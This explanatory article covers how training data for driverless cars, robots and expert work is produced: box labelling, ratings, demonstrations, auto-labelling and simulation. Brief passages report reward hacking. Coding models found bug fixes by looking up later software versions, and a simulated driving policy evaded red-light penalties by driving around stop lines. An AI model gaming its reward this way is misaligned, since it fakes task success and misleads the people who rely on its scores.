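# Training data for driving, robots and expert work: labelling, simulation, demonstration and task specification

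## What training data supplies and how people contribute to it

Training data is the recorded material from which a machine-learning model learns its behaviour. The model is a program with a very large number of adjustable values, and training changes those values step by step so that the program's outputs fit the data better. The program learns to tell a lorry from a bridge, or a sound legal memo from a weak one, from examples or scores rather than from a rule that someone has written down. People supply examples and scores for driving, robotics and professional work by drawing boxes around cars, comparing answers, steering robot arms from a distance or writing up assignments from their own jobs. Simulators, which are programs that imitate the physical world, supply much of the rest.

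What a supplier has to deliver depends on how the model will learn. Three methods are in common use.

### Three kinds of learning

Supervised learning uses examples paired with labels. A label is a statement that a person or program attaches to recorded data, such as "this box contains a car". The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) illustrates the method with photographs of cats and dogs. The algorithm trains on many pictures labelled with the right word, then has to choose the right word for a new picture. Supervised learning cannot use unlabelled examples, even if a firm has a million hours of unlabelled video.

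Imitation learning needs recordings that pair what an expert perceived at each moment with what the expert did next. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives the example of a person controlling an agent by keyboard or joystick while the computer logs both. Each moment becomes a supervised example, labelled with the expert's action, for training a model called the policy to choose actions. The recordings don't need to include scores for the actions, so *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, recommends the method for car driving and conversation, where experts are available but a good scoring formula is hard to write.

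Reinforcement learning needs situations for the policy to act in, a way to work out the consequences of each action, and a score (the reward) for the result. Nobody has to demonstrate the right action, because training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at firms that build training tasks, explain that a model learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, because no attempt scores higher than the others.

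### One left turn, four contributions

At the corner of South Longmore Street and West Southern Avenue in Mesa, Arizona, a flashing yellow arrow lets drivers turn left when they find a gap in oncoming traffic. The driverless-car company Waymo used this corner to explain its methods in *How simulation turns one flashing yellow light into thousands of hours* (2017). A car that turns too soon endangers oncoming traffic, but waiting too long holds up the drivers behind it. Engineers call this an unprotected left turn because no signal stops the oncoming cars. It is the most safety-critical of the 21 driving behaviours in *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), because the car has to judge the gap, avoid people on the crosswalks and stay stable through the curve, all within a few seconds.

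A person can help a program learn this turn by labelling, rating, demonstrating or specifying.

Labelling means taking a recording of the junction and drawing a box around the oncoming car, either in the camera image or in the cloud of points from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The model learns from the box where the car is, and boxes over successive frames give the car's speed. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot's work into seeing, thinking and acting, and in that division boxes are training material for seeing. They don't teach the model whether to go, so a car could drive terribly even if its boxes were perfect.

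Rating starts from behaviour that already exists. Suppose the driving software has planned two paths through the junction, one that pulls out ahead of an approaching van and one that waits for the van to pass. A rater who picks the second has made a preference comparison. The choice ranks the two paths and does no more than that; both might be bad. (With enough such choices, developers can train a reward model, which scores new outputs without a rater.)

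Some projects ask raters to score options as well as choose between them. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 4,021 rare driving situations from Waymo's logs. For each critical moment, a model proposes up to 64 paths, and an automatic sort reduces these, usually to fewer than twelve. The rater picks three, including at least one that shows good driving, and scores each from 0 to 10. Every path starts with ten points and loses two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or poor progress. A developer can then see that waiting scored 10 and edging out scored, say, 6, whereas a choice between the two would show only that waiting was better.

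In a demonstration, the person drives the turn and the car records it. In the same Waymo data, each record contains video from eight cameras, a coarse instruction such as "go left", the car's position, speed and acceleration over the past four seconds, and the path it took over the next five seconds, recorded as four points per second. A policy that learns by imitation has to produce those twenty points from the rest of the record. Waymo collected the recordings from a mixture of manual and automated driving, so a person was driving in only some of them.

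When a demonstration is the standard, every way through the junction except the one demonstrated counts as an error, including those a good driver might have taken. Ratings do not have that defect. Across 19 systems submitted by outside teams, Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between staying close to the path actually driven and scoring well against the raters' judgements. One system was among the closest to the driven paths but scored below most of the others on the raters' scale. Two teams also applied reinforcement learning, and the one that used the rater-based score as the reward gained clearly more than the one that used closeness to the driven path. That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two systems had different training data and the leaderboard ranked them by the rater-based score.

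People who specify a task describe a situation and state beforehand what will count as handling it, without judging or driving anything themselves. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, wrote such a specification for a left turn across the path of an oncoming car. The test begins when the oncoming car starts to enter the junction, and ends when the cars collide or a collision is no longer possible. Cases differ in the distance between the cars and the oncoming car's speed. The team generated 91 cases, leaving out those that any routine manoeuvre would solve and those in which no car could avoid a collision, and ran each three times. To pass, the software had to complete all 273 runs without a collision. Autoware, an open-source driving system, collided in 7 of them and failed. Because the testers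 gave it the exact positions of the other vehicles, poor detection cannot explain the collisions, and more or better bounding-box labels would not have prevented them.

A car that waited at the line until the road was empty would meet the pass condition, because it would never collide. Liu and colleagues therefore graded caution separately, and in about two thirds of the runs Autoware's approach to the turn fell into the most cautious of their five categories. This is good enough for a test, since a reader can look at both results. But if the pass condition alone became the reward in training, training would reward the policy for waiting. The same written task can be used for testing or training. Barber and Denain found that AI laboratories use tasks to train models by reinforcement, to measure them, and to produce worked examples for supervised training.

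Authors need sources for their situations. Waymo (2020) listed national crash databases, its trained drivers' encounters on public roads, functions its engineers had just written, and suggestions from staff. Authors also have to settle details that an experienced driver never puts into words. For example, *From Operational Design Domain to Action* requires a minimum time-to-collision with the oncoming car before the turn may begin, but it writes that minimum as a symbol, so somebody has to choose the number.

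All four contributions have counterparts in office work, often made by the same people. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 on professionals who train AI systems, describes the work of a former journalist called Katya (a pseudonym). On her first project, several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail the standards that made the answer ideal. The answers serve as demonstrations. Each question, together with its standards, is a specified task, and the list of standards is an early form of what the trade calls a rubric. The client cancelled that project within days, and Katya moved to another, where she rated conversations between a chatbot and its users for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions.

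### When a program makes the data

Waymo's engineers built a digital copy of the Mesa junction with the same dimensions, lanes, kerbs and lights, and ran the driving software through it again after every change they made. They also created thousands of variations on a single real encounter, a step they call fuzzing. They changed the speed of the oncoming cars and the timing of the lights, and added cyclists, motorcycles riding between lanes and joggers zigzagging across the street. By Waymo's count, its simulated cars were covering up to 8 million miles a day in 2017.

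A simulator can produce some labels automatically. The program placed the oncoming car, so it already has the exact position and nobody needs to draw a box. Judging the driving still requires people to define a good turn, either as a written pass condition or as a second program that looks for faults, and to choose the encounters worth copying.

Simulated traffic also has to respond as real traffic would. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) compares replaying recorded data to stepping into a video, because the other cars move but don't react to the driverless car. This matters a great deal for a left turn, since a real driver who sees a car edging out may brake. Waymo therefore relies on simulation in which the surrounding vehicles react. Waymo (2026) has also introduced a learned model that generates matching camera and lidar data for scenes its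 cars could hardly collect on purpose, such as a tornado or a flooded cul-de-sac.

### The order of events

Labelling road scenes was the first of these jobs to become a large trade. Through the 2010s, developers of driverless cars paid people to draw boxes around vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in recorded scenes. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a policy could learn from people's choices between pairs of short clips, a method now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It reached a wide public in 2022 with ChatGPT. In a talk included in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a speaker from the data vendor Mercor dates the market for chatbot data from 2020, when crowds of workers wrote sample answers and picked the better of several responses. The speaker's history omits road labelling. Expert tasks followed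 from about 2024. OpenAI had trained its o1 model, released that year, on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check, and laboratories then wanted the same kind of training for work that a program could not check in this way. According to 凤凰网, they have since paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what it means to do a job well.

The older kinds of work continue alongside the newer ones. Appen, a long-established vendor, lists lidar annotation, RLHF and reinforcement-learning environments among its products in *AI Training Data & Human Data for AI Models*. Barber and Denain name Surge, Turing and other suppliers of human-labelled data that now also sell environments. An AFP report in Dawn, *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), treats the people who label pedestrians for cars and those who make chatbots sound natural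 as one workforce. However, some of the work of drawing boxes around objects is now automated. Waymo uses auto-labellers, which are models that label recordings after the drive.

### Questions to ask of a data source

Four questions help compare sources as different as a bounding box and a legal assignment: what information the data gives the model, who can judge whether it is correct, how it fails, and how much one more unit costs. The left-turn example has already covered the first question. A bounding box gives the position of the oncoming car, a rating gives a judgment of how good a path is, a demonstration gives one acceptable path, and a specified task gives the conditions for success without prescribing a path.

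Different sources of data need different people to judge whether they are correct. Almost anyone with normal sight can check a box drawn around an oncoming car. Checking a score for a planned path takes someone who knows traffic law and has practised applying the scoring scheme. For an expert task, the judge may have to be another member of the profession who attempts the task without seeing the answer. Even then, two competent people can disagree about a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy.

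Each source of data also has its own weaknesses. If a labeller misses a car behind a lorry, the model learns to treat such cars as background. Recordings of good driving contain few examples of recovering from a mistake, so the policy learns little about what to do after making one. Raters of the Waymo paths check each candidate against the other vehicles' recorded movements, so they may mark down an early turn for a conflict that the oncoming driver would have avoided by slowing. Simulated drivers may brake more readily than real ones. Specified tasks carry a risk of reward hacking, where the policy earns a high score without doing what the task's author meant. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described coding models that found the fix for a bug by looking up later versions of the same software.

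The time and money needed for one more example depend on the type of data. Once a simulator exists, another simulated variant takes only computing time. Recording another ordinary left turn takes about as long as the turn itself. Unusual turns are harder to find. Xu and colleagues searched 6.4 million miles of driving with an automatic filter, which kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers then rejected about 70% of what the filter had found. An expert task takes hours of a professional's time, and several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said the usual price was between $200 and $2,000.

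## Labelling driving scenes

A driverless car's perception software turns sensor readings into a list of nearby vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists and their positions. Developers need labelled recordings to train it. The usual label is a cuboid, a three-dimensional box around the object. Much of the published research on drawing and checking cuboids uses the Waymo Open Dataset.

*Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) describes the first release of Waymo's driving dataset, which contains 1,150 recordings of about 20 seconds each. At ten lidar frames a second, that is about 230,000 frames, or 6.4 hours of driving. Waymo's annotators labelled these frames with about 12 million cuboids, roughly fifty per frame. Waymo now lists 2,030 labelled recordings.

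### From recording to boxes

Six hours is a tiny part of what a test fleet records, so researchers must first choose which scenes to label. Sun and colleagues took city and suburban scenes from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View. They took the test scenes from a separate area so that a model couldn't score well by learning particular streets. The mix still resembles ordinary driving. Of the 798 training scenes, 646 are in daylight and only 79 at night. The lidar labels include about 60,000 vehicle tracks (a track is one object followed through one recording) but only 620 cyclist tracks, so a model trained on them gets very little practice with cyclists.

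Next, annotators need written rules for what a box should contain. *Mixed Signals* (2025), a dataset that combines lidar from three vehicles and a roadside unit, includes its full annotation instructions. A car's box includes the side mirrors but not the antenna. A bicycle's box includes the rider, and a pedestrian with a pushchair gets a single box, but a truck's box excludes a car carried on the truck. A vehicle's box keeps the same dimensions throughout the recording, even in frames where the lidar captured only one corner. A vehicle that passes behind something and reappears keeps its identity number.

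Some of these choices affect how long labelling takes. Waymo's boxes are always upright, but annotators for *Mixed Signals* tilt each box to match the slope and lean of the object, which can halve their speed, according to a note in the instructions.

An upright cuboid needs seven numbers: three for the position of its centre, three for its length, width and height, and one for the direction the object faces. Placing it is hard because laser pulses return only from surfaces that face the sensor. A car straight ahead may appear as a flat patch of points from its rear window and bumper, so the annotator has to decide where the front of the car is without any points there.

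Experienced annotators solve this by using the rest of the recording. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2023) observed in *Once Detected, Never Lost* that annotators first box an object in the frames where its shape is clear. They then carry the box forwards and backwards to frames where only a few points remain, using the object's movement to judge its position. All the boxes on one object share an identity number and form a track. Sun and colleagues count about 113,000 lidar tracks, so the average track lasts a little over a hundred frames, or ten seconds.

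Some projects save time by labelling only occasional frames and letting software fill in the rest. *Do Spinning Radar Doppler Velocity Measurements Improve Vehicle Detection and Tracking?* (2026) describes a radar dataset whose annotators drew boxes in every twentieth lidar frame, and warns of errors where objects don't move at a steady speed. Suppose the lidar records ten frames per second, so the hand-drawn boxes are two seconds apart, and a car brakes evenly from 10 metres per second to a stop between two of them. The car travels 10 metres in total, 7.5 of them in the first second. Software that assumes a steady speed would put it at 5 metres after that second, an error of 2.5 metres.

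Waymo's annotators also drew two-dimensional boxes on the camera images, in a separate pass from the lidar work. Trained labellers then reviewed both sets of boxes in several rounds.

### How well two boxes agree

A reviewer can see that a box is badly placed, but comparing thousands of boxes requires a numerical measure. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the space two boxes share divided by the total space they cover. Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that don't overlap score 0.

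Suppose one box exactly fits a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, and a second box of the same size sits half a metre too far forward. The two boxes share 4.0 metres of length and together span 5.0, so the IoU is 4.0/5.0 = 0.80. If the second box is instead half a metre too far to one side, the boxes share 1.3 metres of width and together span 2.3, so the IoU is 1.3/2.3 = 0.57. The sideways error lowers the IoU more because the car is narrower than it is long. With both errors at once, the IoU is 0.47.

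Waymo's benchmark counts a vehicle box as correct if its IoU with the labelled box is at least 0.7. An otherwise perfect box can therefore be off sideways by about 32 centimetres. At a stricter threshold of 0.8, which researchers often report as well, it can be off by about 20 centimetres. The threshold for pedestrians is 0.5 because they are much smaller.

Researchers score a set of boxes with average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100. Each box has a confidence score. Taking only the most confident boxes usually gives high precision (most of them are correct) but low recall (they cover few of the objects). Including less confident boxes raises recall and tends to lower precision. AP averages the precision over all levels of recall. Missed cars, boxes around nothing and slightly misplaced boxes all lower it.

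### Auto-labelling

By 2021 Waymo's researchers had a program whose boxes were nearly as good as an annotator's by this measure. *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes the program. It labels recordings after the drive, so it can take minutes and use later frames to correct earlier ones, whereas software in the car has a fraction of a second and can use only what the sensors have picked up so far.

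The program first cancels out the movement of the car that carried the sensors, then runs a detector over the recording five lidar frames at a time. The detector processes each scene at ten rotations and merges the results into one set of boxes. A tracker then links the boxes across frames by predicting where each object will be next and matching the prediction to a box that overlaps it.

The program then separates vehicles that never move from those that do. A very simple classifier does this with more than 99% accuracy, using the distance between the first and last box and the scatter of the boxes' centres.

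For a parked vehicle, the program pools every lidar point that landed on it during the recording. If Waymo's car came up behind a van and then passed it, the early frames have points on the van's rear and the later ones on its side. Together, these points outline much of the body. The program fits one box to this combined shape and copies it into every frame.

Pooling would smear a moving car along the road, so the program handles moving objects frame by frame. For each frame, it combines the points from that frame and the two on either side with the object's boxes from up to fifty frames before and after, which trace its path. The program always handles pedestrians this way, because even a person standing still moves their arms and head.

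Qi and colleagues found that the five-frame detector placed 74% of parked vehicles with an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.7, while the full program placed 82%. To measure how much the later frames helped, they limited the program to past frames, and it placed fewer than 78%. Processing a 20-second recording took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the detector accounted for nearly all of that time.

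To compare the program with people, the team picked five recordings at random and had three experienced labellers, from a group of twelve, re-label each one independently. Against Waymo's published labels, the labellers averaged an AP of 86.45 for vehicles at an IoU of 0.7, and the program scored 85.37. At 0.8 the labellers' lead grew, with 60.49 against the program's 56.93. Most of that difference came from errors in height. When the researchers compared the boxes from above, ignoring height, the program was ahead at 0.8, with 87.55 against 86.27.

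Five recordings is a very small sample. People also made the reference labels, so the scores measure agreement with Waymo's earlier annotators and can't show who was closer to the car's real position. The program had an advantage because it had trained on hundreds of recordings from the same collection and could have learned those annotators' habits, such as how much room they leave around a car. People agreed with each other less closely than the researchers expected. The new human boxes overlapped the published ones with an average IoU of about 0.81, which is roughly the result of shifting a box half a metre along a car's length. For vehicles more than 50 metres away, the average was 0.73.

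Later programs passed the human score on the same five recordings. Fan and colleagues reached 90.19 at an IoU of 0.7 and 66.28 at 0.8. They extended every track in both directions, reasoning that an object which appears in one frame must have existed in the frames before and after. Their program took only 46 seconds to process a 20-second recording. Ma, Yang and colleagues, in *DetZero*, scored 90.24 and 67.61 at the same thresholds by estimating each object's size, position and confidence separately. *A Differentiable Optimization Framework for Registering Sequential Bounding Boxes with Point Cloud* (2026) still describes modern auto-labelling as detecting, tracking and refining.

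Fan and colleagues tested whether their program's higher score meant that its boxes were better than the annotators'. They had experienced annotators carefully re-label 1,000 vehicles on which the program and Waymo's labels disagreed. The new labels and Waymo's matched each other less closely than either matched the program's, so the published labels contain a fair amount of noise for difficult vehicles. Because the sample included only disputed cases, the result is little evidence about ordinary cars in clear view. The program's score also depends partly on following the annotators' conventions. Fan and colleagues delete any box with no lidar points inside it, even when the object was there, because annotators don't label such objects.

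### Training on machine-made labels

Qi and colleagues tested the auto-labels by using them to train a detector fast enough to run in a car, which they call the student. With human labels on all 798 training recordings, the student's AP for vehicles was 71.2. With human labels on only 79 of them, a tenth, it fell to 64.3. The team then trained the auto-labeller on those 79 recordings, had it label the other 719, and trained the student on all 798, which brought its AP to 70.0.

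Ma and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own program. In *MotionSync*, Ahuja, Sai Sudhakar and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at the chip company Qualcomm. They used a tracker built for the car and a second pass that corrects its tracks once the recording is complete. The experiments used different detectors and scoring rules, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

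| Student model | All human labels | A tenth | A tenth plus auto-labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, vehicles | 71.2 | 64.3 | 70.0 |
| Ma and colleagues, vehicles | 75.4 | 66.9 | 74.4 |
| Ma and colleagues, pedestrians | 77.5 | 67.1 | 78.9 |
| Ahuja and colleagues, three classes | 67.4 | 53.6 | 62.4 |

In every row, the auto-labels recover most of the performance lost by cutting human labels, and for pedestrians they more than recover it. Ma and colleagues examined the pedestrian result and found that their program labels fewer pedestrians than people do, especially distant ones that are hard to see. A student trained on these labels produces fewer false positives, which raises its AP. The higher AP may not make the student better for driving, because it has also learned to ignore some distant pedestrians.

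Ahuja and colleagues also separated the effect of label quality from that of having more labels. With a tenth of the human labels, the student scored 59.1 using boxes straight from the tracker and 62.4 using corrected boxes from the same tracker. With a quarter of the human labels plus corrected boxes, it reached 96.9% of its score with all the human labels.

Auto-labels can also help a model adapt to a new place. Qi and colleagues tested the student on recordings made in mostly rainy weather in Kirkland, Washington. It scored 59.4 without any training data from Kirkland and 64.2 with auto-labelled recordings from there. Training on the student's own labels for the new recordings raised its score by only about a point.

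### Where labels go wrong

Objects with few lidar points are the hardest for the programs. Of the objects that Fan and colleagues' program missed completely, half had fewer than five points and 90% had fewer than 24. Many were in view for less than two and a half seconds, which was too short for better frames to make up for bad ones.

When something such as a bus blocks the view of a car, a real-time tracker has to end the car's track or guess where the car is going. If it guesses wrong, the car ends up with two separate tracks that a person has to join. Ahuja and colleagues' second pass fills these gaps using frames from before and after, but only if the acceleration this implies is possible for a real vehicle. It leaves the other gaps open because annotators take longer to fix a wrong box than to add a missing one.

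Later data doesn't help if the lidar never gets a clear view of a vehicle. *Drones as Annotators* (Zhu, Wang and Feng, 2026) adds a drone above the road. Its camera picks up vehicles that are hidden at street level, while the lidar on the ground supplies exact distances. The combination beat existing auto-labelling methods on a dataset with both drone and ground recordings, but it requires flying a drone over every scene.

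Unusual objects and postures are another weak point. Qi and colleagues found that their program missed people who were sitting down and sometimes put vehicle boxes on things shaped like cars. Processing can also remove rare road users. MS3D++, a widely used method that combines several detectors, discards cyclists during its refinement step, and training a student model on the resulting labels would not reveal the omission. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) describes a modified version that keeps them.

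The list of categories also limits what gets labelled. In the lidar data, Waymo's annotators labelled vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. A mattress in the road is none of these, so it gets no box, however clearly it shows up in the data. Rare events are hard to find, and a program trained on ordinary traffic may be least reliable on recordings that contain them.

Other labelling errors come from the instructions. Under the general rules for *Mixed Signals*, annotators leave unclear objects unlabelled, but under the rules for cuboids they put them in an "unsure" category, which is missing from the list of categories. That list groups electric bikes with motorcycles, while the definitions in the same appendix group them with bicycles. The two also differ on mopeds, which one groups with personal mobility devices such as Segways and the other with motorcycles. Two careful annotators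 could follow this document and label the same object differently, and a reviewer could not tell which label was right.

*ROD-Dataset* (2026), a collection of street obstacles photographed from a pedestrian's viewpoint, lets a model draw the boxes, partly because a program applies the same convention every time, though the convention may be wrong. People then accept, correct or reject each box. How much work this saves depends on how many boxes reviewers keep. *LabelAny3D* (2026) reports that reviewers accepted 3,146 of 5,373 machine-made boxes (59%) unchanged and made small corrections to the rest. Those boxes were for everyday photographs, so the share could be quite different for lidar recordings of traffic. Reviewers may also approve a plausible box without checking it, and they can easily overlook an object that has no box.

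### Learning to drive from recordings

A developer can avoid much of this labelling by using recordings of human drivers to train a single model that turns sensor data into a path for the car. Engineers call this end-to-end driving, and it is a form of imitation learning.

A 20-second Waymo recording has around 10,000 cuboids, but training a model to imitate the driver requires only the path as a label, and the car has already logged that. A firm with many cars on the road also collects more examples every day. Tesla and the British company Wayve have built their driving software around models of this kind.

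However, a recorded path contains much less information than a set of boxes. Suppose a driver slows down because a child is standing half hidden behind a parked van. A box around the child gives the reason directly, but the recording shows only that the car slowed. The model could just as well connect the braking with the van, the time of day or a shadow on the road. Enough varied recordings should rule out the wrong explanations, but for rare situations there may never be enough.

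Boxes also help engineers find faults. If a car with separate perception software fails to stop for a pedestrian, they can check whether the software detected the pedestrian. When a single model produces only a path, they can't check this unless the developers also train the model to output the objects around the car. Engineers also need the positions of everything else on the road to test whether a planned path would have hit anything. Qi and colleagues intended auto-labels for such uses from the start, as well as for building simulations and training models to predict how other road users will move.

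Waymo's public data includes 2,030 recordings with perception labels, 103,354 with the paths of surrounding objects and a map, and 5,000 for end-to-end driving. For the end-to-end recordings, people mainly picked out rare situations and scored possible paths. Waymo has also added more detailed labels to the perception set, including key points, which mark positions such as a person's joints, and segmentation, which assigns a category to each lidar point or image pixel.

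Waymo still uses large numbers of boxes drawn by people to train perception models. *STELLAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with up to 500 million parameters on 50 million ten-second segments of driving. The full dataset has 431 billion 3D boxes, far more than people could draw, so nearly all of them must come from an auto-labeller, which the team had trained on a subset with human labels. A second stage of training used 600,000 segments that people had annotated, and a short final stage used the 798 training scenes of the Waymo Open Dataset.

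The team ran a smaller model with and without the earlier stages, and scored it on average precision adjusted for whether each box faced the right way. Training on the 798 scenes alone gave 66.8. Training first on the 50 million auto-labelled pieces raised the score to 71.5, and adding the human-annotated stage in between raised it to 75.7. There was only about one human-labelled piece for every eighty auto-labelled ones, but the human-labelled pieces added nearly as much. The test doesn't show how much they would have helped without the auto-labelled stage, but it suggests that human labels were still useful after training on 50 million auto-labelled pieces.

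On the public validation scenes, under the harder scoring rule, the largest model beat the best earlier system by 6.4 points for cyclists, 1.7 for vehicles and 1.3 for pedestrians. More driving data presumably includes more cyclists, which may explain the larger gain for cyclists, although the model also used more kinds of sensor data than many of its rivals. Adding recordings helped less as the dataset grew. Li and colleagues attribute this to repetitive road scenes and the limited quality of the auto-labels.

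## Generating data in simulation

Another million miles of ordinary recorded driving adds few cyclists and almost no near-collisions, so developers use simulators to produce the situations their recordings lack. At each time step, often a tenth of a second for driving, the simulator computes the next state of the scene from the current state and the policy's action.

A simulator labels objects automatically, even a cyclist hidden behind a bus. Engineers can also restart from the same moment as often as they like, and simulated crashes hurt nobody. *Robots Must Be Ephemeralized* (2021), a post on a Google robotics researcher's personal blog, adds that simulation spares researchers from maintaining thousands of robots that wear down at different rates.

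People still have to supply the scenes, the behaviour of everyone else in them, and the reward. Lorica (2026) points out in *I changed my mind about world models* that building a simulation with the properties that decide success takes a lot of labour. Software is taking over part of this work. O'Shei (2026) describes in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* research by Kaiyuan Chen, Shuangyu Xie and others in which coding agents set up the simulated scene and write the reward. If a simulated arm keeps failing to get a syringe into a disposal box, an agent can reshape the box or rewrite the reward. O'Shei warns that the policy then learns to suit the simulator's assumptions about friction and sensors, so somebody still has to test the policy on a real arm.

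A reward alone is sometimes not enough to learn a task. *From Simulation to Reality* made two-handed piano playing learnable from sheet music by adding experts' annotations of which fingers to use.

### Replaying and altering recorded drives

The easiest way to get a realistic scene is to copy a real one. Engineers load the map and the recorded movements of every road user, then let the policy drive in place of the car that made the recording. They can then alter the scene, as Waymo did with its variations on the Mesa junction.

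When the policy leaves the recorded route, there is no camera footage from its new position. Some simulators build a 3D scene from the recorded images and render it from other angles, but Waymo reports that the rendered images break down if the new route is too different from the original.

The other road users are harder to simulate, because in a plain replay they don't react to the policy's car. Many simulators control them with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's speed mainly from the gap to the car in front. In Waymax, a simulator that runs on Waymo's recordings, cars controlled by this formula adjust their speed but still follow the path the human driver took. If the policy's car is somewhere the original car never was, one of them may drive into its side.

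### Randomised physics

Robots that walk or grip things need a simulator that computes forces. The course notes Stanford's *Sim2Real Robot Learning* write each step as

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), e)

where x is the state of the robot and its surroundings, u is the action, and e stands for properties such as mass that engineers have to fill in. They never know e exactly. A policy that trains with a single guess may come to depend on it, and then fail with a gripper that is slightly more slippery.

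Domain randomisation trains a policy on many guesses about the real world's physical properties. Engineers choose a range for each property, and the simulator draws new values for every attempt without giving them to the policy. The policy has to find behaviour that works across the whole range, and the engineers hope that the real robot falls inside it. They can vary colours, textures and lighting in the same way. Robotics groups developed the technique between about 2017 and 2019. In 2019, OpenAI used it to train a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube, and it is now routine. Its main drawback is the work of choosing the ranges, as Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*.

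The technique also works for cars. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained simulated drivers on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and gave each car a hidden coefficient of friction μ between 0.7 and 1.3. The tyres can accelerate the car by at most μg in any direction, where g is 9.81 m/s². Taking a bend of radius r at speed v requires an acceleration of v²/r, so the highest possible speed is √(μgr). For a bend with a 20-metre radius, that is 42 km/h for the most slippery car and 57 km/h for the one with the most grip. A policy that can't infer μ must drive slowly enough for the most slippery car, which is slower than necessary for most of the others.

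The team also multiplied each car's steering and acceleration by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Policies trained without these factors made no meaningful progress when the team moved them to CARLA, a simulator with more complex steering, because they turned too much or too little. A move to a physical car could surely make a policy fail too.

### Self-play among simulated drivers

In self-play, one policy drives every vehicle in the simulation and learns from all of them at once. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes only starting positions and destinations from Waymo's recordings, and the policy decides how to drive between them. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) uses a single policy to control up to 64 road users in a scene. They crash frequently at first. The traffic improves as the policy does, and nobody has to write rules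 for the other drivers.

GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple, uses no recordings. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) start with eight synthetic maps containing 136 km of road, which the program stretches, shears and mirrors at random. It places up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians on a map and gives each a destination. Each road user receives the positions and speeds of its neighbours, but not their destinations. The program scores their actions and updates the policy they all share. Most moments of driving are uneventful and teach the policy little, so training skips up to 80% of them and concentrates on those that turned out better or worse than expected.

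The reward adds points for progress and deducts them for collisions, red lights and harsh manoeuvres, with different weights for each driver. Sisask and colleagues built a similar system and published their formulas. A car gains 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint and loses C(1 + 0.1v) points for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second, where C is a random number between 0 and 1 drawn for that car. At 10 metres per second, a driver with C = 1 loses 2 points, equal to the reward for eight waypoints, while a driver with C = 0.05 loses 0.1, less than the reward for one. Each driver receives only its own weights, so the policy has to learn to cope with reckless drivers it can't identify in advance.

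A full GIGAFLOW run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put the cost at less than $5 per million km, so the whole run costs under $8,000. In their tests, the resulting policy beat the best earlier system on each of three public benchmarks, although each of those systems was built for a single benchmark.

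In a long test in the GIGAFLOW simulator, with every driver set to prioritise safety, the cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police. The comparison doesn't show that the policy drives more safely than a person, because the simulated cars met only careful copies of themselves and got the positions of nearby vehicles directly from the simulator. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that claims about physical driving must wait for work on transferring the policy to real cars.

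When Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce the approach, their two models scored between 17 and 30 out of 100 on three sets of CARLA routes, where GIGAFLOW had scored between 92 and 99. The gap has several possible causes. Their models were about a tenth of the size, and one trained on 57 years of driving and the other on 630. Both trained on Tartu's streets, whereas GIGAFLOW had trained on altered versions of CARLA's own maps. The model that crashed less hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as GIGAFLOW, so most of the gap came from errors in following traffic rules and routes.

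This model's red-light violations show how much its driving depends on the exact wording of the reward. Sisask and colleagues examined 110 of them. In about 84%, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red, which their reward allowed but CARLA's rules did not. The rest were reward hacking, because the penalty applied only to crossing a red stop line, and each line covered only the lane entering the junction. The policy learned to swing into the oncoming lane and drive around the line. GIGAFLOW rarely ran red lights, although its reward was very similar as far as they could tell, and they cannot explain the difference.

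Self-play's earlier successes were mostly in zero-sum games. Driving depends on cooperation, and cars that practise only with each other may settle on customs that no person shares. For example, they might all learn that the longer vehicle goes first at a narrow gap, which could fail when one of them meets a human driver. *SPACeR* (2025) addresses this by rewarding the policy for acting as a model of human driving would. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) combines about 63 years of self-play with 200 recorded nine-second scenes, which amount to 30 minutes of human driving out of the 75,000 in the full dataset. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises an earlier method of this sort because penalising departures from human recordings also discourages the policy from finding better ways to drive.

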